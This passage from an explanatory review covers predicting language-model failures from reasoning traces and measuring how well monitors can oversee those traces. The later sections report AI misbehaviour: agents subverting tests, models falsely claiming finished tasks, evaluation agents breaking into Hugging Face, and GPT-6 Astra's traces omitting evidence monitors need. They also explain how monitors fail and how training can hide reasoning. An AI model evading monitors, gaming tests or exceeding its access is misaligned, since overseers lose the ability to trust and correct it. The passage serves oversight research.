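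The two museum models show when voting works. Suppose we run each model 15 times independently and break ties at random. Model B's single answers are right 40% of the time, but its vote is right about 53% of the time, because the wrong votes split between the market and the park. Model A's wrong votes all go to the market, so its vote is right only about 21% of the time. With many more runs, the vote would be almost always right for Model B and almost always wrong for Model A. Agreement between runs would also be misleading, because Model A's winning answer, which is usually wrong, would typically get about 60% of the votes, more than Model B's correct answer would get.

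Hägele and colleagues tested a method similar to voting, averaging the probabilities that o4-mini gave to each answer option on GPQA over groups of up to 32 runs. Variance was inversely proportional to the number of runs in the group, while bias didn't change. They note that averaging is impractical when a model acts in the world, because it usually can't undo its actions and start again from the same position.

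### Uncertainty inside a single trace

Repeated runs are expensive, so Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, looked for warnings in a single one. They used the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. If these are p₁, p₂ and so on at position t, the entropy is

Hₜ = −Σᵢ pᵢ · ln pᵢ

Entropy is high when several tokens are about equally likely. For example, it is 0.69 when two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, but 0.10 when one has 0.98 and the other 0.02. Thoria and colleagues also calculated four related signals, including the gap between the two most likely tokens. They took the mean and maximum of all five signals over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens of a trace, and trained a simple classifier to predict from these ten numbers whether the final answer would be wrong.

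They expected to find two patterns:

- In committed failure, the model settles on a wrong path early. Predictions should improve as the classifier sees more of the trace, reach a peak and then get worse, because the later text adds only noise. Thoria and colleagues call the peak the commitment point.
- In persistent uncertainty, the model never settles. Every further stretch of text adds information, so the whole trace gives the best prediction.

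To tell the two apart, they compared scores for the beginning of the trace with scores for all of it:

Δ(T) = PR-AUC(first T tokens) − PR-AUC(whole trace)

PR-AUC measures how well the classifier picks out failures, and a random classifier's score is about equal to the failure rate. A positive Δ means the beginning of the trace predicts failure better than the whole trace does.

They applied this to nine models of 2 billion parameters or more, on mathematics, science and coding questions. After exclusions and splitting one model's results on one benchmark by difficulty, they had 23 combinations of model and question set. They classified 14 as committed and nine as persistent, and report that the framework's predictions held in 20 of the 23.

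That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because all 14 committed combinations were bound to fit the prediction. Thoria and colleagues call a combination committed if its best early window beats the whole trace, and the prediction for these combinations is a positive Δ. The best of several windows will also tend to look a little better than the whole trace by chance. Six of the nine persistent combinations fitted the opposite prediction, and the other three had a Δ very close to zero.

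The average effect across the committed combinations was small (Δ = 0.013, 95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.020), and the intervals for most individual combinations included zero. The clearest case was Gemma4-31B on coding problems, where the first 256 tokens scored 0.43 and the whole trace 0.37. Thoria and colleagues class Qwen3.5-9B on GPQA as persistent even though its first 400 tokens scored slightly higher than its whole trace, because the difference was well within the noise.

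Even a clear peak wouldn't prove that the model had committed to an answer at that point. Five of the ten numbers are means, so routine text that follows a few moments of real doubt dilutes their effect. A peak also comes from a model's results on a whole set of questions, so it can't show where a particular run went wrong. Tracking the answer's probability step by step, as Scalena and colleagues did, or reading the answer with probes comes closer to observing commitment directly, but both methods need more access to the model.

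### Where the uncertainty signal works

Thoria and colleagues found the method workable when a model fails on 15% to 60% of questions. Below that range, there are too few failures to learn from, so they excluded Qwen3.5-9B from the tests on GSM8K, where it failed on only 1.1% of the problems. Above it, too many questions are too hard for the model, and the signals no longer distinguish failures from successes. A strong model doing routine work will often fail less than 15% of the time, which limits the method where people rely on models most.

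The traces also differ from the long ones that reasoning models usually write. Thoria and colleagues asked every model to reason step by step, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which had no reasoning training. In many combinations the first 2,048 tokens gave the same result as the whole trace, so most of those traces can't have been much longer than that. A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens and changes method several times may show a different pattern.

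Thoria and colleagues argue that majority voting fails on committed errors because the model repeats them in every run. Model A does this. But a model that settles early within each run may still settle on different answers across runs. It could commit to the market within 100 tokens in one run and to the park just as early in the next, and a vote would then help.

The voting test used 15 runs on each GPQA question. One of the three models, Gemma4-31B, belonged to the committed group and the other two to the persistent group. For all three, the agreement rate predicted failure far better than the uncertainty signals from one run, with PR-AUC scores of about 0.78 and 0.42 respectively. If voting missed committed failures, the agreement rate should have predicted failure poorly for Gemma, and adding the uncertainty signals should have helped most there. Adding them raised the score by only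 0.026 for Gemma, compared with 0.035 and 0.045 for the others, and all these gains were within the margin of error on 198 questions. The test therefore gives little support to the idea that voting misses committed failures in practice, although Gemma's commitment on these questions was also weak.

The signals were more useful for deciding when to vote. With Gemma, the extra runs could be skipped for the 30% of questions where a single run looked most confident, and none of those were questions the vote would get wrong. With Qwen3.5-9B, this worked for 20%.

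### Trace length as a warning

Length is the simplest signal in a trace, and an observer can often get it even when the company hides the text. A long trace may suggest that the question is hard. On MMLU, Hägele and colleagues found that accuracy dropped as average reasoning length rose, and that different sizes of Qwen3 reasoned at length on largely the same questions.

Yet Palod and colleagues (2025) argue in *Performative Thinking?* that the link between trace length and problem difficulty is brittle. According to Thoria and colleagues' summary of the finding, a model's trace length reflects approximate recall of its training data rather than an adjustment of computation to the problem. If so, the link would hold for questions like those in training but could fail on others, as it did when researchers gave a maze-trained network an empty grid.

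The reasoning models that Shojaee and colleagues tested wrote shorter traces as puzzles neared the difficulty at which the models' accuracy collapsed. A short trace from these models could therefore mean that a puzzle was easy or that it was too hard for them.

Even where the length of the reasoning tracks difficulty, it may not predict an error. o1's long reasoning on rare acronyms nearly always ended in the right answer, and for a given GPQA question, longer runs were about as accurate as shorter ones. The extra tokens may mean that the model needed to do more work and did it successfully.

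Length can also distort other measures. Failed runs tend to be longer, so Thoria and colleagues removed everything after the final answer before calculating their signals. They then skipped voting on the 20% of questions with the most confident runs. They caught all the questions on which Gemma's vote failed, but only 65% of them when they left the extra text in.

### What each forecast needs and what it misses

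| Basis of the forecast | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| How common the task and the answer are | Some knowledge of the training text and of the likely answer | Which individual questions and runs will fail |
| Rated demands | Ratings for the question and the model's results on many rated questions | Differences between runs, and some failures on new benchmarks |
| Agreement between runs | Several runs and answers that are easy to compare | Errors that most runs share |
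| Token probabilities | One run, its probabilities and past runs with known outcomes | Confident errors, and failures of models that rarely fail |
| Trace length | One run and its token count | Whether the extra work succeeded |

Only forecasts from the task are available before the model starts, so they suit deciding whether to use it at all. Agreement between repeated runs is probably the best guide to whether a particular answer is right, but it takes many times as much computation. Token probabilities need only one run, if the developer provides them. Thoria and colleagues had probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each position from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they could not test Claude models, which provided no probabilities at the time.

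Counting what a trace contains, as Nyandwi and colleagues did for Behavioral Lift, also needs only one run. But this method has some of the same weaknesses as using trace length, because an expression of doubt may reflect a hard question.

An error is hardest to detect from a model's runs when the model makes it confidently every time. Repeated runs give the same wrong answer, the token probabilities may be high and the trace may be no longer than usual. Predicting the error would require the model's record on similar questions. For a route-planning question, that could be earlier failures on maps with a closed street.

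## What observers can learn from traces, and why this is becoming harder

People who oversee a model often want to know something more specific than whether its answer is wrong. For example, a company using a coding agent may want to know whether the agent fixed a bug or tampered with the tests that should have caught it. Researchers use the term "monitorability" for how well an observer can identify such properties of a model's behaviour. The observer is usually a second language model, called a monitor.

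*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) proposed a way to measure this and applied it to OpenAI's models and a few others. The measure doesn't require a trace to be faithful, that is, to report what actually produced the answer. A follow-up by Guan, Wang and colleagues, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace leaves out part of the computation, but a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow it. Conversely, a faithful trace in French would be useless to a monitor that couldn't read French.

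### Scoring an observer

To score a monitor, researchers need to know what the model really did. Guan and colleagues built 13 evaluations across 24 environments, using three ways of finding out:

- In intervention evaluations, they change something in the prompt, such as adding a patient's own opinion to a medical case, and see whether the model's answers change. The monitor has to say whether the addition influenced the answer. Hint tests belong to this group.
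- In process evaluations, they use problems with only a few known solutions. One question asks how fast a muon, a short-lived particle, was moving if it travelled 1,000 metres before it decayed. Experts listed three ways to solve it, and when the model gets the answer right, the monitor has to find one of them in what the model wrote.
- In outcome-property evaluations, the result itself shows what the model did. If a coding task is impossible and the model's code still passes the tests, the model must have subverted the tests.

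The score is

monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of runs with the behaviour that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of runs without it that the monitor does not flag. A monitor that flags 80% of the runs with tampering and does not flag 90% of the runs without it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that decides by coin flip scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

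Accuracy would be misleading here too, because models misbehave at different rates. If an agent tampers with its tests in 1% of runs, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99% of the time, but it scores 0 on the product.

A high score is easier to get in intervention evaluations, where nobody can tell which individual answers the intervention changed. Suppose a model picks one of four options 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time when a hint favours it. The hint must then have caused at least 0.60/0.85, or 71%, of the answers that match it, and a monitor that flags 71% of them gets full marks for detection. But if the model follows the hint in 80% of runs and guesses in the rest, the hint caused 0.80/0.85, or 94%, of those answers. The monitor would then have missed at least a quarter of the answers that the hint caused.

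The first version of the score was also distorted by noise, because it included every question on which the intervention appeared to have an effect. When there is no real effect, about half of all questions will still show a positive one by chance. In the corrected version, Guan and colleagues use part of the samples to test whether an effect exists and the rest to calculate the score. An apparent fall in monitorability late in one of OpenAI's training runs was an artefact of this problem.

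### What a trace adds to the actions

Guan and colleagues compared monitors given only the model's actions (tool calls, their results and the final answer), only its trace, or everything. The monitor, usually GPT-5 Thinking, had middling scores with actions alone, did much better with the trace alone, and generally did best with everything.

The clearest misses came from tasks that the model couldn't complete because a tool was broken or information was missing. Some models claimed to have finished anyway. Lying about this takes hardly any reasoning, so there may be nothing in the trace for a monitor to find. This fits the argument that traces are most informative when the model needs them for the task.

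Comparisons between companies are less reliable because every monitor was an OpenAI model, and traces from other OpenAI models may have been easier for it to interpret. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the least monitorable traces of the models tested, but it scored relatively high when the monitor was given only its actions.

A newer test had the opposite result. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of them when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full trace. The true positive rate fell from 0.81 to 0.49, but we can't calculate the score without the false alarm rate. According to Exame, OpenAI's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, gives neither the number of records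 nor a reason for the drop.

One possible reason is that the trace contained an acceptable-sounding explanation for an action that would have looked suspicious on its own. People make a similar mistake when they believe a wrong answer because they find its trace convincing. AISI also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. A single comparison of unknown size doesn't outweigh the broader results from Guan and colleagues, but it is a reason not to assume that showing a monitor more can only help.

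### Reasoning length and model size

Monitors generally did better when the model reasoned for longer. This held when Guan and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of the same model, so differences between models don't fully explain the pattern.

Guan and colleagues also measured monitorability during the reinforcement learning of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. It rose at the start of both runs and then stayed mostly level, apart from a considerable dip in the middle of the Codex Max run. It largely rose and fell with the length of the traces. They conclude that reinforcement learning didn't materially reduce monitorability at the scale they studied, but two runs from one company are a small sample.

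Larger models were harder to monitor. Instead of running a large model at low effort, a developer could run a smaller one at higher effort and get similar capability with better monitorability, probably because the smaller model has to write out more of its working. The longer reasoning takes more computation overall, which Guan and colleagues call a "monitorability tax". Inc. Russia notes that longer traces can also slow replies, which matters to companies that handle millions of requests.

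The monitor scored substantially better in many environments when it also received the trace the model wrote while answering follow-up questions. Guan and colleagues call this finding preliminary. The model writes this second trace after it has acted, so the trace may be only a justification, but it can still help a monitor detect what happened.

### Explaining a failure from traces

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited METR to investigate, as Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* recounts. METR's report, published that August, covered the agents' reasoning as well as their behaviour. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have acted mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answer keys.

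The actions alone might not have shown which purpose the agents had, because the same break-in could have served either. The difference matters for prevention, because protecting the answer keys better would do little to stop agents mainly interested in the scorer.

The motive is still less certain than the actions. METR said only that this seemed to be the main one, so there may have been others. The blackmail experiments suggested that the reason an agent writes down may not be what drives it, and a motive that no agent wrote down would not appear in the traces. Resampling could test whether the stated interest in the scorer changed what the agents did, but this would be hard to do with agents that had already affected systems outside their own.

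### Perplexity and what a model can do without writing

In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), traces seemed to work well for monitoring. Earlier that year, researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this might not last. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives stronger reason for concern.

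The study measures no-CoT capability, which is what a model can solve by direct answering. It finds that this improves with some changes to a network's architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text that it didn't see in training:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σᵢ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token at position i. If the model gives every token in the text a probability of 0.25, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. At a probability of 0.5, perplexity is 2.

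Companies often report the logarithm of perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a figure of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, which Microsoft puts in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. If that is a natural logarithm, the perplexity is about 2.27. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the company's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.14. A small drop in perplexity can evidently accompany a large gain in ability, though other parts of training were also improving. Perplexity also depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into tokens, so figures from different companies are comparable only if both match, as they did for Microsoft and OpenAI.

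Predicting text better can require more computation within a forward pass. Suppose a text about the museum gives the two legs of the river route as 6 and 4 minutes and continues "so the walk takes". To give "10" a high probability, the network has to do the addition without writing it out. A base model that has become good at many such predictions may later need fewer written steps. This explanation of the link is plausible, but perplexity scores cannot prove it. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also reports a strong correlation between base-model perplexity and what the finished models can do without a chain of thought.

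Changes in architecture can have a similar effect by letting the network do more computation before each token. Suppose a problem takes 60 steps, each of which depends on the one before, and a forward pass can carry out five. The model then needs 12 passes and has to write 11 intermediate results before the answer. If a pass can carry out 20 steps, the model needs to write only two intermediate results, and if it can carry out all 60, the model can answer directly. Looped transformers are one way to increase the number of steps per pass. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI recently made a change that lets its models think for longer before each token, and that this may make their reasoning less transparent.

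The argument for trusting traces on tasks that need written steps still holds, but it covers fewer tasks as models get better at solving problems without a chain of thought. These models could also form larger implicit plans than the rhymes researchers have confirmed so far, although solving a problem in the activations doesn't necessarily involve planning there.

The study's measures are imperfect proxies, according to its summary. A model that can solve a problem directly may still write out its working, and a monitor may still catch it. Even so, OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more capable.

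Slow progress in OpenAI's base models may help explain why the earlier results looked better. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's perplexity figures as showing little difference between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and rapid improvement since GPT-5.3. The OpenAI models in *Monitoring Monitorability* came from the end of that slow period. Their traces may have stayed informative partly because their base models had hardly improved at working without them.

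### Less evidence in GPT-6 Astra's traces

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, states that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's traces are less likely to include incriminating information. The system card, as The Stack quotes it, says the traces are shorter, are more often empty or nearly empty, and often "omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs". OpenAI also found that Astra has more control than Sol over what its traces contain.

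In September, OpenAI said it was confident that architectural changes hadn't caused the drop, which it linked to Astra's ability to do tasks without writing them out first. Two months later, an OpenAI study found that some architectural changes increase that ability. Both statements can be true if the changes in Astra were of a different kind. But if an architectural change lets a network compute more before each token, greater capability and the new architecture aren't separate explanations for the drop.

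Most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed it to do so. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often. If those monitors relied on the traces, some of the apparent improvement might be only because Astra's traces revealed less of its misbehaviour.

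The trend has continued with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitoring in some tests.

### Who can read the traces

Outside researchers often can't check such claims, because many providers give them only summaries of the traces. Guan and colleagues had to leave out the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series and Claude 4 models for this reason, and the four-in-a-row study lost 13 of its 27 models. Independent evidence about traces therefore comes mostly from open-weight models and older proprietary ones, which may differ from current frontier models in the respects that matter here.

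A summary isn't an adequate substitute for the full trace. If the summary contains nothing suspicious, a reader can't tell whether the trace didn't either or the summarising model left something out. A reader also can't resample a trace from a summary, or count how often a planted hint appears in the original text.

Access can also come with conditions. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI models to process the full traces, and that AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. The restriction may have worsened the problem of shared blind spots, since AISI couldn't give the same traces to a monitor from another company.

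In April 2026, OpenAI released most of its evaluation datasets and the code for its score, so other developers can measure their own models in the same way. It also says it will report monitorability in the system cards of future frontier reasoning models. Outsiders can run the tests on open-weight models, but for closed models they still depend on the developer for the traces or the scores.

### Training pressure on traces

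Outcome rewards don't depend on what a trace contains. But if a developer penalises a model for writing about a forbidden shortcut, the model may learn to leave the shortcut out of its trace while still using it. For this reason, OpenAI aims not to grade traces during reinforcement learning.

Guan and colleagues broke this rule deliberately to test whether their evaluations would detect the effect. They rewarded one model, about the size of o4-mini, for traces that made its later actions hard to predict. Monitorability fell sharply, at first mainly because the traces became much shorter. It kept falling after their length had stabilised, by which time some consisted of a single filler word such as "Weasel". In a second run, they penalised three specific topics, including discussion of cheating on tasks. The penalty clearly reduced monitorability in only one of the 13 evaluations, so a narrower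 set of tests could easily have missed it.

Training can also put pressure on traces unintentionally. A penalty on length encourages a model to compress its reasoning. Rewards for how the final answer reads can also change how the trace reads. A new model trained on an older model's outputs may inherit its habits.

OpenAI later discovered that it had accidentally graded traces. In part of the reinforcement learning for several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, the language models that scored responses could also see the traces. OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability but said it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, exposing the traces in 8% of training episodes for three of its models.

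Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed a draft of OpenAI's analysis and mostly agreed with it. The two main pieces of evidence weighed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* are that seeing the traces had no easily measurable effect on the rewards the graders gave, and that the monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. The reviewer writes that OpenAI's investigation removed 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

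The rest of the concern is about rare statements. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, graders with access to the traces scored 1.5% of the runs. Suppose that in 0.1% of those, the model mentioned a goal that its developers hadn't intended, and the grader lowered the reward. That would affect about 15 runs in a million (the review gives 150, apparently an arithmetic error). That is too few to noticeably change the average reward or the monitorability score, but frontier training is so extensive that these runs might still be enough to teach the model not to mention the goal.

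Redwood Research puts the chance that the accident suppressed statements of this kind at about 3%. If it did, monitors would probably detect harmful actions about as well as before, and the main loss would be early evidence that the model had such a goal. OpenAI also ran experiments, most of which applied this pressure to more samples than the accident did. The properties of the traces that OpenAI measured didn't change substantially. The reviewer finds this convincing for those properties, but points out that much less pressure might affect rare admissions.

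### Rewarding informative traces

Avoiding pressure on traces may not be enough if models need them less and less. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards traces for carrying information about the model's own output. The quantity they try to increase is called mutual information:

I(trace; output) = H(output) − H(output | trace)

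H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty used earlier for tokens. Suppose a model recommends the river in half its runs and the market in the other half. Before we read a trace, our uncertainty about the recommendation is 0.69. If the trace always makes the recommendation clear, no uncertainty remains, so the mutual information is 0.69. If the traces read the same whichever place the model recommends, the mutual information is zero.

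Calculating this exactly for long texts isn't feasible, so the training uses an estimate. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), an earlier paper by the same lead researchers, describes one method. The model writes 16 responses to the same prompt, and a trace earns a higher reward if it fits its own output better than it fits the other 15. This requires no monitor and no labelled traces. Bakker and Anwar stress the absence of a monitor in their summary of the newer paper, because a model trained against a monitor may learn to deceive it.

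Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three models whose traces had become less monitorable, one through compression, one through training against a monitor, and one through fine-tuning on synthetic documents. The method restored most or all of the lost monitorability in each. When they applied it to models with undamaged traces, monitors reading the traces and probes on the activations both became better at predicting unsafe responses. More of the reasoning also affected the answer. This agrees with Yu and colleagues, who improved a small model's traces by adding two measures of trace quality to the reward.

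According to the earlier paper, mutual information between trace and output is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient. A trace in a private code could identify the output perfectly and still be meaningless to a monitor. A readable trace could also identify the output but omit the cause of the decision. For example, if a model always begins with "I'll recommend the park" before recommending the park, the trace fully predicts the output but need not mention the friend whose habit influenced the choice. The reward would therefore help an observer predict what the model does more reliably than it would help explain why.

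The three damaged models were also made for the experiment, and their traces had deteriorated because of specific training. GPT-6 Astra's traces seem to have become less informative at least partly because the model can do more without them. Extra training might make such a model write more, but if it doesn't need the text to reach its answer, the text could be an explanation written for the reader rather than the reasoning that produced the answer.
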